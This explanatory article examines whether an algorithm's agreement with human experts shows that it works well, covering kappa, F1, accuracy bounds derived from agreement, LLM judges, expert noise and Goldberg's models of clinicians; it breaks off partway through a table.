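# Does agreement with human experts show that an algorithm is working well?

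## What does it mean to validate an algorithm by its agreement with experts?

Organisations now use software to make or suggest decisions that trained people used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, what mark an essay deserves, whether a benefit claim needs investigating, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Before relying on such a system, they want evidence that it works, and one common kind is agreement with experts. An evaluator gives the algorithm and some qualified people the same cases and calculates the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which both give the same decision.

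The reference standard is whatever an evaluator compares the algorithm's answers with. It could be a laboratory test, or a later outcome such as whether the patient fell ill. When an evaluator validates an algorithm by its agreement with experts, the reference standard is the experts' decisions, which usually come from one of three sources.

The cheapest way to compare an algorithm with experts is to use archived cases. The evaluator runs the algorithm on cases that experts decided in the ordinary course of their work, without a test in mind, and compares the results. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes the medical version, in which developers use the diagnosis that the treating physician entered in the health record at the time.

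An evaluator with more money can recruit experts to judge a set of test cases without seeing the algorithm's answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did this to check an LLM judge, a large language model that does grading people would otherwise do. The judge had scored other models' answers to legal questions. A legal expert, helped by two students who verified every cited norm, then scored 323 of the same answers without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each answer. The judge was stricter, with an average score of 2.32 out of 5 against the humans' 2.85. It rated 8.8% of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the humans rated 41.8% useful. The paper treats the judge's lower figure as a conservative floor because the judge misses most of the answers the humans found useful, but this reasoning assumes that the humans are right.

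A single expert may have odd habits, so many evaluators convene a panel and use its consensus. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, a study of CT scans, two senior radiologists each read 229 examinations for 16 kinds of abnormality without seeing the AI's output. They discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. Panels can also set the labelling rules in advance. In *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026) polled a panel, mostly eye specialists, on which grading scale developers should use for software that screens for this common cause of blindness. The panel chose a scale whose stages predict later loss of sight, so the labels reflect a patient's risk as well as the graders' agreement.

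### The two-by-two table

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims. An expert flags 100 of them for investigation, an algorithm also flags 100, and 60 claims appear on both lists. Everything an evaluator can compute from this comparison comes from four numbers: 60 claims flagged by both, 40 by only the expert, 40 by only the algorithm, and 860 by neither.

| | Expert flags | Expert does not flag | Total |
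|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm flags** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Algorithm does not flag** | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The expert and the algorithm make the same decision on 60 + 860 = 920 claims, so the agreement rate is 92%. This is only slightly higher than the 90% that a program would score if it flagged nothing and read none of the claims, since it would still agree with the expert on the 900 claims the expert left alone.

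Cohen's kappa is an agreement measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a blog post, shows with dice why the correction is necessary. Two people decide whether a picture contains a guitar by each rolling a die and answering yes on a six. They will agree 72% of the time without looking at the picture. In the benefits example the expert and the algorithm each flag a tenth of claims. If they did so at random they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims and both pass over 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond luck, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond luck:

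κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

For the program that never flags, expected agreement is 90% and observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is 0.

Whether a kappa of 0.56 is good depends on the scale used to judge it. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) quotes two verbal scales. On one, 0.56 is "moderate", but on the stricter one, moderate begins at 0.60. The department credits the lenient scale to Cohen, but it comes from Landis and Koch in 1977, who offered no evidence for their cut-offs. Kappa has other weaknesses when one answer is much rarer than the other.

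Machine-learning researchers more often report F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the algorithm's flags that the expert also raised, here 60 out of 100. Recall is the share of the expert's flags that the algorithm also raised, which in this example is again 60 out of 100. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An algorithm that flagged all 1,000 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, and its F1 would be 0.18. F1 is calculated without the 860 claims that nobody flagged, so the program that never flags a claim scores 0.

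Precision and recall treat the expert's answers as the right ones, which is easy to forget because both sound like measures of accuracy. Department for Transport analysts distinguish between treating the human and the machine as peers, which people usually do when they use kappa, and treating the human's analysis as the gold standard, which they usually do when they use F1. One cannot tell from the arithmetic which approach is appropriate. If the expert and the algorithm are swapped in the table above, precision and recall trade values, but F1, kappa and the agreement rate do not change.

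The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to keep the two attitudes apart by using different terms. Under its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a developer should report a test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) only after comparing it with the best available method of establishing who has the condition. The FDA calls only that method a "reference standard", which is narrower than the sense used above. A developer who compares the test with a lesser method should report the same fraction as "positive percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

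### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently experts decide the same case, compared with each other or with themselves on another day. Validity is how well a decision or score captures what it should capture. Unofficial Google Data Science illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that gives the same reading every time someone steps on it is reliable. If it always reads five pounds too heavy, it is still reliable but less valid than the doctor's scale. If someone used it to measure height, its readings would still be consistent, but they would measure the wrong quantity, even though taller people tend to weigh more.

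Decision algorithms are often built to predict something related to, but different from, what their users want to know. For example, a file of claims that caseworkers flagged records which claims they found suspicious, not which were actually invalid. The two are correlated, but nobody can tell how closely from the file alone. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrowed the vocabulary of validity from the social sciences to address this problem. They want developers to ask whether an algorithm's target is suitable before asking how well the algorithm predicts it.

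### Four things "working well" can mean

The most modest meaning is that the algorithm makes the same decisions as the experts, flagging the claims a caseworker would have flagged. An agreement rate measures this directly, and for some purposes that may be all an office wants.

A stronger meaning is that the algorithm is correct, so that the claims it flags really are invalid and the others are in order. Accuracy in this sense is the share of cases it decides correctly, judged by the facts rather than by another person's opinion. Measuring accuracy usually requires a reference based on evidence other than the expert reading the algorithm is supposed to match. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of tumours on the surface of the eye, treats agreement with specialists and agreement with the tissue laboratory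 as separate outcomes. Three specialists reached a consensus on each case from records and images, without knowing the tissue results.

Even a correct decision may not help anyone. A benefits office might flag exactly the right claims but take so long to process them that honest claimants go without money. In medicine, there is little evidence on whether AI devices improve patient outcomes, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows. Most such devices reach the American market through a process that requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, but not that patients fare better.

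Finally, a system has to keep working and complying with the law as conditions change. New kinds of claimants apply, forms change, and legislatures amend entitlement rules. A program that matched last year's caseworkers perfectly will keep applying last year's rules after the caseworkers have learned new ones.

### Why evaluators use expert agreement anyway

Developers validate algorithms against expert judgment mostly because the alternatives cost more or do not exist. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the options for a cancer-detection tool. Biopsies would give an externally validated answer, but most patients never have one, and obtaining results for everyone in a large data set would take enormous investment. Diagnoses already in the records are easy to get. Recruiting a panel of experts falls between the two. It can be slow and expensive, but medical developers commonly do it. For some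 tasks, no better standard than expert judgment exists. For example, specialists have no single agreed method for checking where the edge of a brain tumour lies.

Developers may also use expert judgments for convenience when a better answer key exists. Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months in a health care organisation, where they watched managers examine a breast-cancer tool that had outperformed every expert in its main test. The developers had built the answer key by asking radiologists to judge from a single mammogram, the same image the software received. The managers' own standard was to check such a diagnosis against pathology results and the patient's later health, and they decided to build a new tool with better labels.

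### Two current examples

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for building LLM judges and tries it out on AI models' answers about the news. Senior practitioners explain in interviews how they would assess sample answers. A small group turns the interviews into written standards, which other experts use to label a new set of answers. Engineers then adjust the judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

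The procedure includes two tests. First, experts working separately must agree with each other, reaching at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. If they cannot, their labels are not a stable standard for evaluating a machine. Second, after a senior expert has settled any disputes, the judge must exceed an F1 of 0.70 against the experts' labels on answers that the engineers did not use for tuning. The results on these held-out sets of roughly 100 to 160 items were as follows.

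| What the judge decides | Alpha between two experts (95% interval) | F1, judge against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

Political lean misses the first bar, though the paper still reports an F1 for it and calls the result promising. For state control and neutrality the estimate passes but the interval runs well below 0.67, so only the source-type standard clears the test comfortably. (The two columns use different scales, and 0.97 beside 0.69 does not mean that the judge beat the experts.)

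In spotting problematic sources, the judge that used the written standards agreed with the experts more closely than two AI coding agents that had to invent their own rubrics. Its kappa with the experts was 0.79, while the agents' were 0.30 and 0.03. This is good evidence that the procedure gets a machine to judge the way the experts do. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another panel of equal standing might have set different targets.

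The public-sector example is Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI that sorts the public's written replies to government consultations, some of which draw more than 100,000 replies. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit and approve it, and a language model then assigns themes to each reply. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first trial on a live consultation, held by the Scottish Government on cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the replies among themselves and corrected the assigned themes where they disagreed with Consult. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of replies, and the average F1 score was 0.76. The evaluators note that there is no set definition of a good F1 score and "no objective truth" about which theme is correct.

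The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a later, far larger trial for the Department for Work and Pensions, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 replies on disability benefit reform. It calculates F1 for each reply and averages the scores. For example, if a reviewer assigns themes A and C and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Over 70,738 replies, each checked by one reviewer, the average was 0.816, and reviewers changed nothing in 73% of cases. In an earlier batch of 17,000, pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI uses 0.710 as its human baseline, the rate at which experts agree with each other, and concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

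That conclusion needs some care because reviewers in both batches started from Consult's answer on their screens, so they weren't deciding from scratch as in the Colombian case. The two scores also come from different batches, and policy staff gave further feedback on the themes in between. Within a single batch of replies from a website campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against human reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. When single reviewers checked a later batch of campaign replies, the score rose to 0.86.

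The evaluators looked beyond the average and found that the ranking of common themes, which is what policy staff mostly use, moved by only half a place per theme. F1 was nearly the same for respondents with and without a disability (0.819 and 0.815). After the consultation closed, they checked another 200 replies to each of the 17 questions, in case late replies differed from early ones, and found an F1 of 0.849.

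### What the inference assumes

To get from a figure like 92% or 0.816 to the conclusion that an algorithm works well, in any sense stronger than reproducing the experts, one has to assume most of the following:

- The experts are usually right.
- Another expert, or the same expert on another day, would have decided the cases the same way.
- The algorithm and the experts do not make the same mistakes on the same cases.
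- The experts reached their decisions without being swayed by the algorithm's answer.
- The level of agreement that experts reach among themselves is a good enough mark to aim for.
- The average does not conceal bad performance on rare cases, serious cases or particular groups of people.
- Each case has one right answer, or else the experts' judgement is what makes an answer right.
- The test cases resemble those the algorithm will meet in use, and will go on resembling them.
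- Decisions that match the experts' lead to good results once people act on them.

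## What does an agreement rate tell us about accuracy?

In the benefits office described above, the expert and the algorithm made the same decision on 920 of 1,000 claims. To know how many claims the algorithm decided correctly, we would also have to find out who was right about the 80 disputed claims and whether both were wrong about any of the other 920. The agreement rate does limit what the algorithm's accuracy can be, and for yes/no decisions we can calculate the exact limits with a little algebra.

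### The agreement identity

Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, h the expert's accuracy, and p the share of cases that both decide correctly. Every case falls into one of four groups.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | p | a − p |
| **Algorithm wrong** | h − p | 1 − a − h + p |

With only two possible answers, an expert and an algorithm that are both wrong must have given the same answer. They therefore agree in the top-left and bottom-right groups, and the agreement rate A is the sum of the two:

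A = p + (1 − a − h + p) = 1 − a − h + 2p

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same equation in terms of error rates. An evaluator who has only the agreement rate has one equation with three unknowns (a, h and p), so infinitely many combinations of values fit.

Knowing the expert's accuracy helps. In every dispute exactly one party is right, so the algorithm's lead over the expert is the share of cases where it alone is right, minus the share where the expert alone is right. These two shares add up to 1 − A, which means the lead cannot be larger than that in either direction:

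h − (1 − A) ≤ a ≤ h + (1 − A)

Suppose an algorithm agrees 90% of the time with an expert who is right 85% of the time. The algorithm's accuracy could be anything from 75%, if it is wrong whenever they disagree, to 95%, if it is right whenever they disagree.

Low agreement with an expert who is usually right shows that an algorithm is doing badly, even if nobody examines the disputes. When the expert is right, the algorithm is right if it agrees and wrong if it disagrees. Its accuracy and agreement rate can therefore differ only because of cases the expert gets wrong, so the gap between them is at most the expert's error rate, 1 − h. For example, if an algorithm agrees 50% of the time with an expert who is right 90% of the time, its accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

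If nobody knows how accurate the expert is, even a very high agreement rate rules out very little. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, point out that reversing all the true answers and replacing each error rate e with 1 − e fits the observed decisions equally well. An expert and an algorithm that agree on 92% of claims could therefore both be right nearly all the time or wrong nearly all the time. Assuming that most of the deciders do better than chance resolves the ambiguity. This assumption is usually reasonable for trained people, but the agreement data cannot confirm it.

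Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives limits of this kind for medical tests, separately for sick and healthy people. His main example is BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In its final authorisation study, the test missed 15.4% of the people who had tested positive by laboratory PCR. PCR also misses infections, and Obradović assumes from the literature that it detects 90% of them and never gives a false positive. If the antigen test missed everyone PCR missed, its true miss rate was 1 − 0.9 × 0.846 = 23.9%. The study's data limit how many of those people the antigen test could have caught, so its true miss rate was at least 20%. The published miss rate was therefore too low, as long as the 90% assumption is about right.

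### Independent errors, and what happens to rankings

The identity becomes simpler if the algorithm is just as likely to be right on the expert's mistakes as on the expert's successes. Statisticians would then say that the two make independent errors. In that case p = ah, and

A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Consider three algorithms that an evaluator compares with an expert who is right 80% of the time.

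| Algorithm | Accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the expert | 80% | 100% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| As good as the expert, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. A perfect algorithm would agree with the expert only 80% of the time, because it would disagree whenever the expert was wrong. An algorithm that is also 80% accurate, but whose errors are independent of the expert's, would agree 68% of the time. Both would be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

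Ranking the three algorithms by agreement puts the copy first and the perfect algorithm second. The copy and the independent algorithm are equally accurate, but their agreement rates differ by 32 percentage points. An algorithm can also be less accurate than the expert and still rank above the perfect one. For example, one that copies the expert but reverses a random tenth of the decisions would be right 74% of the time and agree with the expert 90% of the time.

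Ranking candidates by agreement does work if all their errors are independent of the expert's. Rearranging the formula gives A = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)a, so agreement rises with accuracy whenever the expert does better than chance, but more slowly. With an expert who is right 80% of the time, a ten-point difference in accuracy produces only a six-point difference in agreement, which a small test can easily fail to detect.

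A simulation in *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, shows how a difference between two models can disappear when they are scored against human labels. The simulated human coders each have an 80% chance of labelling a record correctly. Two of them label all 100 records, and a third settles their disagreements. Two simulated language models, one slightly better than the coders and one slightly worse, had a recall (the share of relevant records they found) of 0.81 and 0.77 when measured against the truth. Measured against the coders' final labels, both had a recall of 0.63. This was a single small run, so the exact figures mean little, but many real evaluations are no larger.

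An evaluator might try to correct the experts' labels by re-examining only the cases where the algorithm and the experts disagree. If the re-examination finds the right answers, it shows exactly how much more or less accurate the algorithm is than the experts, because the cases where they agree don't affect the difference. But it doesn't show how accurate either of them is, because it misses the errors they share. In the Potsdam simulation, this procedure raised the weaker model's measured recall from 0.63 to 0.79, which is higher than its true recall.

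Evaluators of LLM judges still rely heavily on agreement to rank them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that the established benchmarks use raw agreement as their headline measure. Some judges moved as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Differences between the benchmarks' tasks could explain some of this movement, but a judge's rank on one benchmark is clearly a poor guide to its rank on another.

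### How far the independence formula can be trusted

Even when two deciders do not influence each other, the formula for independent errors can fail because some kinds of case are harder for both. Suppose that 10% of benefit claims are invalid. The expert and the algorithm each catch half of the invalid claims and correctly clear 95% of the valid ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each is right on 90.5% of claims, so the formula gives 82.8% agreement. They actually agree on 86.5%, because both do badly on the invalid claims. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the general objection that agreement depends on how accurate each decider is for each true answer, so it cannot be calculated from overall accuracy alone. The agreement identity still holds, since p counts all the cases that both get right, whatever the reason.

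Experts may also make one kind of error more often than the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) considers people who mark a model's answers as right or wrong, and shows that the share they mark right is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

where θ is the model's true accuracy, s is the share of correct answers that the people accept, and α is the share of wrong answers that they accept by mistake. Suppose s is 95% and α is 20%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%, but one that is right 50% of the time would score 57.5%. The same people would make the good model look worse than it is and the bad one look better. (If someone has measured s and α, the equation can be solved for θ.)

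The independence assumption matters less when the reference standard is nearly perfect. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures automatic graders against a language model's labels, which matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. To estimate how the graders would score against human labels, the paper assumes that a grader is equally likely to agree with a machine label whether or not that label matches the human one. Under this assumption, a grader that agrees with 90% of the machine labels would agree with about 88% of the human labels. Without it, the limits above give a range of 87.5% to 92.5%.

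### Can agreement prove that a model is better than people?

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) try to draw firmer conclusions from agreement data when nobody has the true answers. Using only agreement rates, they prove an upper limit on the average human annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is higher than the humans' upper limit, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

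For the humans, they assume that annotators tend to be right on the same cases. More exactly, when one annotator is right, any other annotator is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible, since most people find the same cases easy. The proof has four steps:

1. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore at least the share of cases on which both are right.
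2. By the assumption, that share is at least the product of their two accuracies.
3. The same inequality holds if one compares an annotator with himself or herself, since the agreement is then 100%.
4. Averaging over all pairs, including the self-comparisons, gives the mean agreement on one side and the square of the average accuracy on the other.

Taking square roots gives the upper bound:

average annotator accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

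Annotators who share errors agree more often, which raises the bound, so shared errors cannot make them look worse than they are. Counting each annotator's agreement with themselves also raises the bound, especially when there are few annotators. Two experts who agree on 68% of cases have a mean agreement of 84% when these self-comparisons are included, which gives a bound of 92%.

Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate bound that leaves out the self-comparisons. In this example it would be 82%, much closer to the 80% accuracy of the experts in the table above. But the bound can be too low if annotators differ in skill. Suppose one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions. They agree on 60% of cases, so the bound is 77% (the square root of 0.6), but their average accuracy is 80%.

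The theorem about the model is that its agreement with the human labels is a lower bound on its accuracy. The assumption is that when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

To prove this, Xu and colleagues split the cases by whether the human label is right. When the label is right, the model is correct exactly when it agrees, so these cases add equally to agreement and accuracy. When the label is wrong, the model can agree only by making the same mistake. By the assumption, it does this no more often than it gives the right answer, so these cases add at least as much to accuracy as to agreement. Across all cases, accuracy must therefore be at least as high as agreement.

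For yes/no questions, this assumption is hard to separate from the conclusion. There is only one wrong answer, so the assumption amounts to saying that the model is right on at least half of the humans' mistakes. If q is the share of those mistakes on which the model is right, then

a − A = (1 − h)(2q − 1)

Unless the humans are perfect, accuracy is at least as high as agreement if and only if q is at least one half. The exact copy repeats every human mistake, so its q is 0. This violates the assumption as badly as possible, and the copy's 100% agreement overstates its accuracy by 20 points. The perfect algorithm has a q of 1 and the independent one has a q of 0.8, so agreement understates the accuracy of both.

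With three or more possible answers, the theorem needs a stricter assumption than the one it states. Suppose there are three possible answers and, when the humans are wrong, a model gives the right answer 36% of the time, repeats their mistake 40% of the time, and gives the other wrong answer 24% of the time. If the humans' mistakes are evenly divided between the two wrong answers, the model gives each of them 32% of the time. It gives the right answer more often than either wrong one, but it still agrees with the humans more often than it is right. The proof works if the model is right in at least half of the cases the humans get wrong.

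Xu and colleagues tested this stricter condition on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated pictures. The models were always right on the pictures where the majority of workers chose the wrong colour. A weaker model was right on 57.9% of the pictures where the majority chose the wrong shape, and a stronger model was right on 89.5%. The first assumption also held, since workers named the right shape 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another worker had been right.

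These tasks favour the theorem, though. The models learned from generated pictures rather than from the workers' answers, and a program that detects and counts objects is unlikely to miscount in the same way as a person. But developers often train models on human labels, and those models can learn the humans' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers to check the assumptions before relying on the theorems.

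They then applied the method to published results on two kinds of language task. One was rating how positive or negative sentences are, using two or five grades. The other was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Task | Proven upper bound for the average annotator | Approximate upper bound | Best model's agreement with human labels |
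|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five grades | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment, two grades | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% (StructBERT) |
| Language inference | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

StructBERT and SemBERT, both from 2020, were the only models above the proven bound. Xu and colleagues concluded that some models had already become "superhuman", with 62% confidence for StructBERT and 99.99% for SemBERT. These calculations allow for the limited number of test cases, but they use the approximate bound. With the proven bound, the same formula gives about 70% for SemBERT and a figure below zero for StructBERT, which means no confidence.

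These results are now mainly of historical interest because language models have advanced so much since 2020. Even then, "superhuman" meant better than the average single annotator, a lower standard than beating a panel or a specialist. More importantly, nobody had the true answers for these tasks, so Xu and colleagues could not check whether the models were repeating the annotators' mistakes.

### The presumption that the experts are better

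In *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (2015), Paul Lehner of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, argues that anyone who measures a system's accuracy by its agreement with experts makes a "de facto assumption" that the experts are more accurate than the system. He thinks this is a poor assumption because researchers have often found that simple algorithms outperform experts in complex judgements.

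His claim holds in the example above, where the expert would score 100% against their own answers and a perfect algorithm would score 80%. If errors are independent and the expert does better than chance, no algorithm can score higher than the expert's accuracy. Obradović finds the same problem in the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests, because a developer who follows it cannot show that a new test is better than the imperfect test it is compared with.

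The usual defence is that the experts have shown that they agree with each other. Lehner asks what would have to be true for higher agreement among raters to imply higher accuracy. He assumes that each case has one correct answer and that raters decide independently. He then proves that expected agreement always rises with expected accuracy only if the raters behave as though all of them had the same chance of being right on every case, and all wrong answers were equally likely. Under those conditions, two raters with accuracy h who choose among N answers agree at the rate

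A = h² + (1 − h)² / (N − 1)

With two possible answers and 80% accuracy, this gives the same 68% as before. With five possible answers it gives 65%, because two people who are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. Lehner finds it difficult to imagine raters who meet these conditions in practice, since some experts are better than others and some cases are harder. He also warns that, on complex problems, about the only way to raise agreement among experts is to choose easy cases, which don't represent the work the system will do.

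His alternative is to treat each rating as fallible evidence and use the ratings to estimate how probable each answer is. In simulations with five possible answers and three raters who were each right 60% of the time, the method estimated a 90% accurate system's accuracy at about 90%, as long as his conditions held. When he broke those conditions and made the raters right only 40% of the time, the estimate for a 90% accurate system fell to about 60%.

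Evaluators of language models now face the same problem when they use an LLM as the judge. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the judge several times, without modelling how often it is wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer treat human labels as an unquestioned gold standard either, because developers now expect models to match or surpass human annotators.

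## How accurate are the experts, and can an algorithm that departs from them be better?

An agreement rate does not measure how accurate the experts are, so researchers test that in other ways. They give the same case to several experts, or to one expert twice, and see how much the answers vary. When they can establish the truth about each case, they score the experts and the algorithm against it separately. The results vary widely between professions, and in some a simple formula does better than nearly every expert.

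### How much experts disagree, with others and with themselves

Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 intensive-care records on a five-point scale, from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe cardiovascular instability. Each record held six measurements that such doctors use routinely, including heart rate and the dose of adrenaline. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) report a Fleiss' kappa (Cohen's kappa extended to more than two raters) of 0.383. These were senior doctors doing a familiar task with identical information, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the result. But this kappa counts a disagreement between A and B as heavily as one between A and E, and some of the disagreement was probably minor.

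To see how such differences affect software, Sylolypavan and colleagues trained eleven models, each on one consultant's ratings, and ran them on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half the records came from patients who left the unit alive within the hour and half from patients who died within the hour. The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed no more often than chance. A hospital could therefore have ended up with a very different tool depending on which consultant's ratings it used. Part of this disagreement comes from the small training sets, though, since the models reproduced even their own consultants' ratings imperfectly, with F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.77.

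Models trained on the consultants' majority ratings were consistently worse than the best models the researchers could build from the same data. The researchers usually got better results when they first left out the consultants whose ratings a model could not learn well.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also collect figures on expert agreement from studies in other parts of medicine. They chose these studies to show that disagreement is common, so the figures do not represent medicine as a whole.

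| Task | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|
| Psychiatrists diagnosing major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Pathologists diagnosing proliferative breast lesions | 0.34 |
| Specialists finding periodic discharges in brain recordings | 0.38 |
| Clinical annotators finding pneumonia in chest X-ray reports | 0.085 |

Companies can run the same kind of test on their own staff. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit, and their book *Noise* (2021) describes one at an insurance company. Underwriters read descriptions of the same customers and each set a premium. For every pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the premiums by the average of the two. Executives expected a figure of around 10%, but the median was 55%, roughly the gap between quotes of $8,000 and $14,000 for the same customer.

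Experts also contradict themselves. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in a *Harvard Business Review* article also called *Noise*, cite software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

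### Noise and bias

*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* distinguishes bias, which is systematic error, from noise, which is random error. Suppose a claimant has received £1,000 too much. One caseworker puts the overpayment at £1,100 and another puts it at £1,300. On average they are £200 too high, which is their bias. Each is £100 away from their shared average, which is their noise. If we measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the mean, the two components add up exactly:

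mean squared error = bias² + noise²

(100² + 300²) / 2 = 200² + 100² = 50,000

Averaging the answers of more caseworkers would reduce the noise but leave the £200 bias in place. Noise is also much easier to detect, because an office can measure it by giving several people the same file, even without knowing the right answer. Comparing their answers would not reveal a bias that everyone in the office shares, because it produces no disagreement.

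An algorithm can be more accurate than the expert it imitates simply by applying the expert's method more consistently. For example, a caseworker might have a method of judging claims that would give the right answer 90% of the time if applied consistently. If fatigue and distraction reversed a random tenth of the caseworker's decisions, their actual accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A program that applied the same method without the slips would be right 90% of the time. It would agree with the caseworker on 90% of claims and be right on nine out of ten of the rest, but an evaluator who used the caseworker's decisions as the reference standard would count every disagreement as the program's mistake. If the caseworker decided all the claims again, they would match their own earlier decisions only 82% of the time, less often than the program does.

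### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians, mostly psychologists, with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the rules were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians neglected base rates. A clinician absorbed in the details of one patient may forget how rare the predicted outcome is.

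*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, *Science*, 1989) reported that statistical methods had equalled or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, found a more modest advantage, with formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were in 6–16%. The rest were roughly ties. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice in practice because it costs almost nothing to run.

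Researchers had fitted most of these formulas to known outcomes, an advantage that many of today's algorithms lack. It is not obvious how software that learns only from caseworkers' past decisions could do better than the caseworkers.

### Goldberg's models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that an algorithm that departs from experts can be better than they are. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, which was then a basic distinction in psychiatry. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. The hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic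 or neurotic.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. Its 11 weights described how much that psychologist relied on each score. He didn't use the hospital diagnoses at this stage, so the model could learn only from the psychologist. He then correlated both the psychologist's ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses.

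For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person. Goldberg had tested these models on the same cases he used to build them. When he instead built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

| Predictor | Correlation with hospital diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
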